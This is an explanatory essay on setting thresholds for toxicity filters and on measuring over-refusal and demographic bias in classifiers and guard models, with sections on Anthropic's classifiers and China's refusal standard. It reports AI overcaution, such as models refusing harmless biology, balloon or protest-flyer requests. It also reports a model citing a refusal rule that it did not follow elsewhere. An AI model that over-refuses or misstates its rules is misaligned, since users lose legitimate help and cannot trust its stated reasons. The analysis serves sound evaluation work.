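Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 5,000 are harmful. The developer can run the filter at a strict setting, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, or at a lax one, with 85% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

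| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 4,750 | 4,250 |
| Harmful messages missed | 250 | 750 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,950 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 81% |

About two-thirds of the strict setting's flags are wrong, even with a false positive rate of only 1%, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. Four out of five of the lax setting's flags are correct, but it misses three times as many harmful messages.

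Moving from the lax setting to the strict one catches 500 more harmful messages and wrongly flags 8,955 more harmless ones, or about 18 false alarms for each extra catch. The strict setting is better only if missing a harmful message is at least about 18 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That would be easy to argue for a threat in a chatbot for children, but hard to argue for a crude joke in a chatbot for adults.

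### Working out the threshold from the costs

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single message. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the message is harmful, c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Letting the message through costs *p* × c_FN on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Blocking is cheaper when:

*p* > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

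If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the developer should block even messages that are about 95% likely to be harmless. Blocking 21 messages right at this threshold causes, on average, 20 false alarms and prevents one miss, which is as bad as the 20 false alarms combined.

The right threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and this can differ between harms. If a service considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm for profanity and 200 times as bad for threats, it should use thresholds of 0.33 and 0.005 respectively.

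Few developers can put a convincing number on these harms. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set limits on false positives instead. Their filters protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the largest share of harmful test requests within three limits. The filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and no more than 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests. The false positive rate on single WildChat messages could not exceed 5%.

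A limit like this is easier to agree on than how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it still implies a judgement about that. If the last step towards the limit adds 50 false alarms for each extra toxic output caught, the developer has in effect decided that a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When harm is rarer or the scores are wrong

If only 500 of the million messages are harmful, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the strict setting catches 475 and wrongly flags 9,995. Fewer than 5% of its flags are correct, compared with 30% for the lax setting. Each additional harmful message it catches beyond the lax setting now comes with about 180 more false alarms, up from 18. If one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the strict setting's weighted error total was slightly lower than the lax setting's before, but is now about four times as high.

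The cost rule still gives a threshold of about 0.05, but that threshold applies to the real probability of harm. Scores calibrated when one message in 200 was harmful will be too high once the share falls to one in 2,000. The developer would have to raise the threshold on the old scores to about 0.33, by the same odds correction as for Perspective's half-toxic collection.

Using uncorrected scores from a half-toxic collection is a much bigger mistake. If 1 real message in 200 is harmful, a message with a raw score of 0.05 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being harmful. Blocking it makes sense only if a miss is about 4,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The correct threshold on those raw scores is about 0.91.

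A developer can check for this by labelling 400 messages that score just above the threshold. If missing a harmful message is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, about 19 of the 400 should be harmful. If only two are, the threshold is far too low.

### Tests of over-refusal

The model itself can also over-refuse, even without a filter. *OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as a mistake whenever a safe and plausible answer exists, a definition common among AI companies. Few requests in random traffic would reveal the problem, so over-refusal tests use harmless requests that sound harmful.

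*XSTest* (2023) tests models with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. One version of Llama 2 replied that asking how to blow up a balloon was "not meaningful". The researchers attributed such refusals to excessive sensitivity to particular words, which is also the main weakness of a blocklist. Changing the system prompt affected the refusals, but not consistently enough to fix the problem.

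OR-Bench generates its prompts automatically, which allows a much larger test. Its definition also covers borderline requests, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Some prompts meant to be harmless may not be, so a developer should read a sample before treating every refusal as a mistake.

Recent results from Anthropic show that refusing more harmful requests doesn't always mean refusing more harmless ones:

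- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.
- In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still handled single harmful requests well.
- In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models.

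Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly traded one kind of mistake for the other, while Opus 5 did well on both. These are the company's tests of its own models, and they cover many harms besides toxicity.

A model that does well on general tests can still refuse a particular task. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90% of the items. Most of these failures were empty replies, and some could have had technical causes. Either way, a moderation team gets no label for the post. A developer who wants a model to screen abuse should test it on abusive posts before relying on its general over-refusal score.

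A very low refusal rate can also mean that a model has missed the danger. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen biological sequences, including some for toxins. The table gives the share of each kind of sequence that the models refused to assess.

| Model | Toxin sequences | Harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

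Haiku 4.5 looks best on harmless sequences, but it let every toxin through. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and made less than a fifth as many mistaken refusals. Refusing to assess a sequence isn't quite the same as recognising a toxin, though, and counting refusals as detections changed the measured recall by about a factor of ten. Anyone publishing such a test should say how they counted refusals.

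### How Anthropic made its filters less costly

Sharma and colleagues' first Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai because the researchers had prioritized catching harmful requests above everything else. The classifiers learned from examples that a language model generated using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. To reduce false alarms, the researchers added many more kinds of permitted content to the list, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. They also switched to a smaller model for the classifiers.

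With the new method, a system covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. The 0.38 figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so the system affected chemists more than the average user.

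*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The first, an older design, used separate filters for the prompt and the reply. The second, an "exchange classifier", read the reply together with its prompt. The third checked everything with a small classifier and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The fourth, the production version, replaced the small classifier with a probe on Claude's activations.

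| Design | Computing, relative to the older design | Share of real queries refused | Serious failures found per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older design in this table refused 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, some of which may have been harmful.

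The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the original. The figures in the last column of the table are less certain, because the testers found only one serious failure in the final system and two in the exchange classifier.

Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the larger classifier, which would clear about 99% of them, and the system would refuse about 500. Cunningham and colleagues measured these rates in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic but blocks nothing. Developers of toxicity filters could do the same before choosing a threshold. They should expect to refuse more than 0.05% of queries, because requests for abuse are much more common than requests for help with weapons, and people disagree more about what counts as abuse.

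### What to do with a flagged message

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the user gets in place of a normal answer.

| Response | What a harmless user loses | What a harmful user can still get | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Nothing from this request | Serious harm that is fairly likely |
| Safe partial answer | Some of the content | The harmless part | Requests that mix acceptable and harmful aims |
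| Warning | A moment's attention | Everything, if they continue | Mild rudeness |
| Human review | Time and some privacy | Nothing until a reviewer decides | Appeals and account suspensions |
| Weaker model | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model can provide | Dangerous expertise |

A service can have more than one alternative to a full answer, each with its own threshold. Suppose refusing a harmless request does the user 1 unit of harm, and refusing a harmful request prevents 20. A partial answer does the harmless user 0.2 units of harm and prevents 16 if the request is harmful. Calculating as before, a full answer is best when the probability of harm is below about 1.2%, a partial answer between 1.2% and 17%, and a refusal above that. If refusal were the only alternative to a full answer, the developer would refuse every request above about 5%.

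OpenAI used a method called safe completion to train GPT-5 to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two training stages. The model first learned to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded helpful answers and penalised unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. The reward also counted indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative.

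This training is based on what the model writes, not on why the user asked. If a user requests a leaving speech that mocks a colleague's stammer, the model could write one that teases the colleague about their parking instead, without any need to establish whether the user is cruel or merely thoughtless.

OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful. Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, but OpenAI reports similar gains in controlled experiments.

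Some requests have no acceptable partial answer. For these, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to explain it and offer something constructive. A user who meant no harm may then learn how to rephrase the request.

Human review quickly becomes expensive. At one minute per flag, reviewing the flags in the million-message example would take 245 hours at the strict setting and 87 at the lax one. Reviewers are also too slow for most live conversations. Their time is better spent on appeals, decisions about suspending accounts, and the samples developers use to check thresholds.

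### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user received a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers strictly and reported that they flagged requests in less than 5% of sessions.

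At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company describes a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. The cost rule supports such a margin when a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm only means a somewhat worse answer. The margin can still produce silly results. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the same question later got a normal answer.

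A biologist's experience may also be far from the 5% average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic had reported very low over-refusal for the model itself on subjects covered by its usage policy, which is compatible with these findings because separate classifiers did most of the blocking. A developer who tests only the model will miss this kind of over-blocking. Averages can also hide false alarms that fall mainly on one group's speech.

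In August, Anthropic reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It also called this a 60% cut in false positives, but some of the drop came from a new rule that allows users to search for software vulnerabilities, which would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate.

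Anthropic at first hid one kind of switch, which affected people using Fable 5 to develop other AI models. It made the switch visible after researchers complained, Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower because people can't probe them as easily. It expected the visible version to cause more false alarms for a while, but called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff". The correction seems right to me only on the grounds that a user who doesn't know about the switch may trust a weaker answer and can't report the mistake.

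Even a visible switch is inconvenient. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead so they can edit the message.

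Anthropic gives vetted professionals looser safeguards and says it also considers "account trust signals" when refining safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5. This fits with base rates, because if harmful requests are much rarer among verified hospital staff than among the public, the same suspicious question is less likely to be harmful when staff ask it.

Passing requests to a weaker model is less useful against toxicity than against weapons development. A model that is worse at biology gives less help to someone making a biological weapon, but it can write insults just as well. A developer could instead pass requests for abusive text to a model with more careful post-training, whatever its general ability.

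### China's limits on harm and refusal

China has a national standard that limits both kinds of mistake. State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to generative AI services for the public and sets these numerical limits:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Limit |
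|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Replies to test questions about listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
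| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024. That document already had sections on a keyword library and a bank of questions for testing refusals, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

These limits cover far more than toxicity. The standard lists 31 risks, including ethnic hatred and many kinds of discrimination, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. A service could therefore meet the limits by removing political criticism that contains no abuse.

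A model could pass the first of the last two tests in the table by refusing every question, or the second by answering every question, but neither approach would pass both. The questions a general-purpose model must not refuse cover subjects that a cautious filter is likely to block unnecessarily, such as China's political system, its history, ethnicity, gender and health. The second test limits only refusals, so a model could pass it by giving bland, officially acceptable answers to questions about history. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that users can get a full account.

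A 5% limit would be very loose for ordinary traffic. In the million-message example, a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 49,750 harmless messages, and only about 9% of its flags would be right. The test questions are more sensitive than most messages, so a service that barely meets the limit on them should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless messages in normal use.

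The sample of 300 questions is also small. A model can wrongly refuse up to 15 of them and pass, so one that refuses 7% of such questions would still pass about one time in ten. With 1,000 questions and the same 5% limit, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

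## Checking whose speech the filters remove

A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's messages are in a particular dialect, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of the harmless messages in that dialect but 0.8% of other harmless messages. The overall rate is only about 1%, even though the filter is more than twelve times as likely to flag a harmless message if it is in that dialect.

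### How harmless words become signs of toxicity

Suppose 60 of the 100 comments in a training set that contain the word "gay" are insults, while only 10% of the other comments are toxic. A classifier lowers its loss by treating the word as evidence of toxicity, so it will overestimate the toxicity of "My gay brother got married on Saturday." This is sampling bias, because the comments that mention the group include too much abuse, even if every label is correct.

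Annotation bias comes from wrong labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in, so part of the problem was their unfamiliarity with the dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

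Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that people with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these people's ratings than to other annotators'. A classifier trained on such labels can therefore overrate the toxicity of a group's speech and underrate the toxicity of abuse aimed at that group.

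Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective gave 27.9% of tweets in African American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. That gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the two sets of tweets may differ in content as well as dialect.

HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, gives clearer evidence because it includes hateful and harmless sentences that share an offensive word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes its results for four classifiers. The classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a slur their own group had reclaimed. They had probably seen plenty of friendly swearing in training and very few reclaimed slurs.

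### What C4's blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that had not been filtered with the blocklist. They used a program trained on 60 million tweets to assign each document to its most likely variety of English.

| Variety of English | Documents the blocklist removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
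| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

Only 31% of the removed documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual. The rest included medical, legal and political writing. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of removed documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

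The dialect figures are less certain than they look because the program that identified dialects learned from tweets and may mislabel web pages. If it associates swearing with African American English, the figures will exaggerate the difference in removal rates.

African American English is rare in C4 mainly because it was already rare before the blocklist was applied. Working backwards from the table, it made up about 0.11% of the documents before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect would have to look for more text in it as well as drop the blocklist.

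### How well the resulting models handle this text

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They paired harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so any difference between the two sets came from the dialect. They also collected harmless tweets that mention minority identities.

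Detoxification raised the model's perplexity most on the tweets about minorities and the tweets in African American English. With the steering method PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap with every method. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi, which uses a second, smaller model to guide each token, the ratio reached almost 400 at an extreme setting.

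Crowdworkers then compared the treated models' continuations with the original GPT-2's. Quality fell more on prompts in African American English than on prompts in white-aligned English, mostly because the continuations went off topic. Training the detoxifiers on comments and testing them on tweets caused some of the loss, but that applied to both dialects. Users who notice the difference may feel they have to switch to white-aligned English to get a useful answer.

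Filtering the training data had a similar effect on the model that Welbl and colleagues trained. When trained on unfiltered data, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for actresses than for actors. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans.

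Loss is a poor way to check an output filter, though. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a filter can raise it:

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) ÷ *n*

Here ε is the lowest chance that the filter accepts a draft, and *n* is the number of tokens in the text. If a filter accepted only one in 100 million drafts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.18 per token, even though the product would almost never mention an actress. A developer should also prompt the finished product for text about each group and check the output.

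### Removal rates by gender and origin

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified the people named in five samples of Common Crawl and looked up their gender and origin. They counted people from former colonies, and minorities such as African Americans, as postcolonial. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
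|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men of the same origin. Some of this gap reflects the list's purpose. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not one of the five most common in the unfiltered text.

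Across the whole corpus, the blocklist reduced women's share of mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2% by the rates in the table. A quality filter had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, removing 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. These figures cover only people well known enough to appear in Wikidata, the public database the researchers used.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

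The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also covered guard models and gender identity. The researchers ran four corpus filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl. One filter, HateBERT, was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The table gives the share of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
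|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of hate terms | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The blocklist and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. The other filters showed little difference, except that the hate terms flagged these sentences slightly less often. The results for non-binary people are less clear. According to the audit's text, the guard models flagged sentences about them more often than sentences about men, but the audit's table shows that Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged them slightly less often.

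These rates are high because the comparison covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one corpus filter had flagged. Qwen3Guard's 68% rate for sentences about transgender people therefore does not apply to ordinary sentences about them. The researchers also counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, which raises its figures for every group.

The selection may also explain part of the gap. The blocklist, which mostly matches sexual words, caught 77% of the transgender sentences and 49% of the cisgender ones. Suppose a guard model treats both groups identically, flagging 80% of the sentences the blocklist caught and 10% of the others. It would then flag 64% of the transgender sentences and 44% of the cisgender ones, not far from Qwen3Guard's results. Comparing the groups only among sentences the blocklist caught would show how much of the gap remains.

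A higher flag rate also doesn't necessarily mean a higher false positive rate, because more of one group's sentences may come from pornography or abuse. In the audit, the two students would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by the filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by the guard models. But the 500 sentences they judged over-represented disagreements between the systems, so their judgements don't give an error rate for transgender people or women.

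The students wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information and 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as goods, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advert for call girls, so that sex workers would stay visible in the data. No threshold on a toxicity score can separate those 41 sentences from the 22.

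The guard models often disagreed with each other. The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. One reason is that the models flag different harms. Among sentences that no corpus filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's warnings concerned privacy or intellectual property. The test was also unusual for guard models, because they received single web sentences as though a user had typed them, without the pages they came from.

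The most striking figures are for sentences mentioning people from Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and the blocklist 99.3%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The audit doesn't give the size of this group, but the list of hate terms flagged 0.2% of it, which is possible only with at least 400 sentences, so a small sample doesn't explain the high rates. Near-identical sentences could explain them, since hundreds of copies of one sexual advert would produce the same pattern. Somebody should read these sentences before drawing conclusions about how filters treat Central Americans.

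### Other languages

A filter can fail speakers of a language by flagging their harmless text or by missing abuse aimed at them. Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless cases resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table shows results for two guard models in five of the languages. One of the models, PolyGuard, was trained on data in all eleven.

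| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard flagged little of Hindi speakers' harmless text because it flagged little Hindi text of any kind, and it missed 77% of the hate. A developer who looked only at false alarms would wrongly conclude that the filter served Hindi speakers best. The 8-billion-parameter version was much better than the smallest at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi.

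Sabadin and colleagues also argue that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers in both ways, since it flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi. The evidence for the missed hate is much stronger, because by their calculation the differences between languages in false alarms were no larger than chance would produce.

Two of the three researchers founded a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the third advises it, so they have an interest in the argument that existing filters rely too much on wording. However, they tested none of the company's products and published the results for each case. The study also used the guard models for a task they weren't built for, since they normally judge requests to a chatbot. The gaps could easily be wider in practice, because the eleven languages include none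 of those with the least training data.

### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

A model can also block harmless speech by refusing a request, even with no outside filter. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish such criticism, while the other five, including Chile, Japan and the United States, do not. The Board had switched off the cloud services' safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

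On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. Rudeness doesn't explain the difference, because the requests had the same wording for every country. When asked for an opinion, the models refused 41% of the time for both kinds of place, so they were not more cautious about restrictive governments in general.

The gap varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and none of the others, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. For five of the other models, the overall rates in the report's text are inconsistent with its table on Taiwan. They seem to match different models in that table, so some of the names may be mixed up. This does not affect the averages across all ten models.

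In some refusals, the model cited a rule that it didn't follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 said it wouldn't write a flyer against Xi Jinping or "any other political leader", but it wrote one against Donald Trump in all five attempts. Taiwan was an exception to the general pattern, because several models refused requests about it unusually often even though it has strong protection for speech.

The Board could not determine the cause. Models may have learned from their training text that criticism of certain rulers is dangerous, or developers may have trained them to avoid putting people at risk. The Board ran its test in Australia, and neither behavior would help a user there who wants a flyer for a legal protest. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that a separate study in *Nature* in May found that governments' influence on non-English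 text can carry over into American models. ChatGPT's answer in English was that China is not generally considered a democracy, but its answer in Chinese was that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

### Reducing the bias without missing more abuse

Sampling bias is fairly simple to fix by adding harmless comments that contain the affected word. In the example with 100 comments containing the word "gay", adding 500 harmless ones lowers the toxic share from 60% to 10%, the same as for other comments, so the word is no longer evidence of toxicity. This doesn't help if annotators have labelled harmless comments as toxic.

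Better labels are harder to get. Telling annotators a tweet's dialect worked for Sap and colleagues, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that it can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. The survey also describes correcting existing labels by using GPT-3 to convert tweets from a Black-aligned dialect to a white-aligned one. If the converted tweet seems harmless, the original may have been labeled toxic only because of its dialect.

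Other methods change how the classifier learns. One measures how strongly each two-word phrase is associated with each label and corrects for those associations. According to the survey, in models trained on two Twitter datasets, it reduced bias against Black-aligned tweets across all the toxicity labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training to train a classifier to rely less on signs of African American English, even when the labels are biased. This method was a response to false positive rates of up to 46% on that dialect. In 2021, Xu and colleagues still called the best debiasing methods "far from perfect".

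The easiest improvement to a training corpus is to stop using a blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. C4's blocklist removed documents in African American English nearly seven times as often as documents in white-aligned English, while Perspective was less than twice as likely to give tweets in African American English a score above 0.5. The comparison is rough because web pages differ from tweets, but replacing the list with a classifier would probably narrow the gap without closing it. Dolma's creators tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, and Stranisci and Hardmeier call them a notable exception among developers.

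Such tests need enough examples to distinguish real differences from chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with the same 10% error rate in ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results, and with 400 cases the gap was still 4.6 points. A developer needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points. The same numbers apply to dialects or any other groups.

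Raising the threshold for everyone is the wrong response to these findings, because it reduces false alarms but lets more abuse through. Davidson and colleagues point out that classifiers over-flag the speech of groups that are often targets of the abuse the classifiers are meant to catch. Weak moderation has also done serious harm. A review commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

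The rule for choosing a threshold should count both the abuse against a group that the filter misses and the group's harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the abuse aimed at a group and wrongly flags 10% of the group's harmless messages. A higher threshold might lower those figures to 55% and 3%, which members of the group could reasonably see as a bad trade. Retraining the classifier on better labels might also reduce false alarms to 3% while still catching 80% of the abuse. Reporting only the 3% would make the two changes look equally good.
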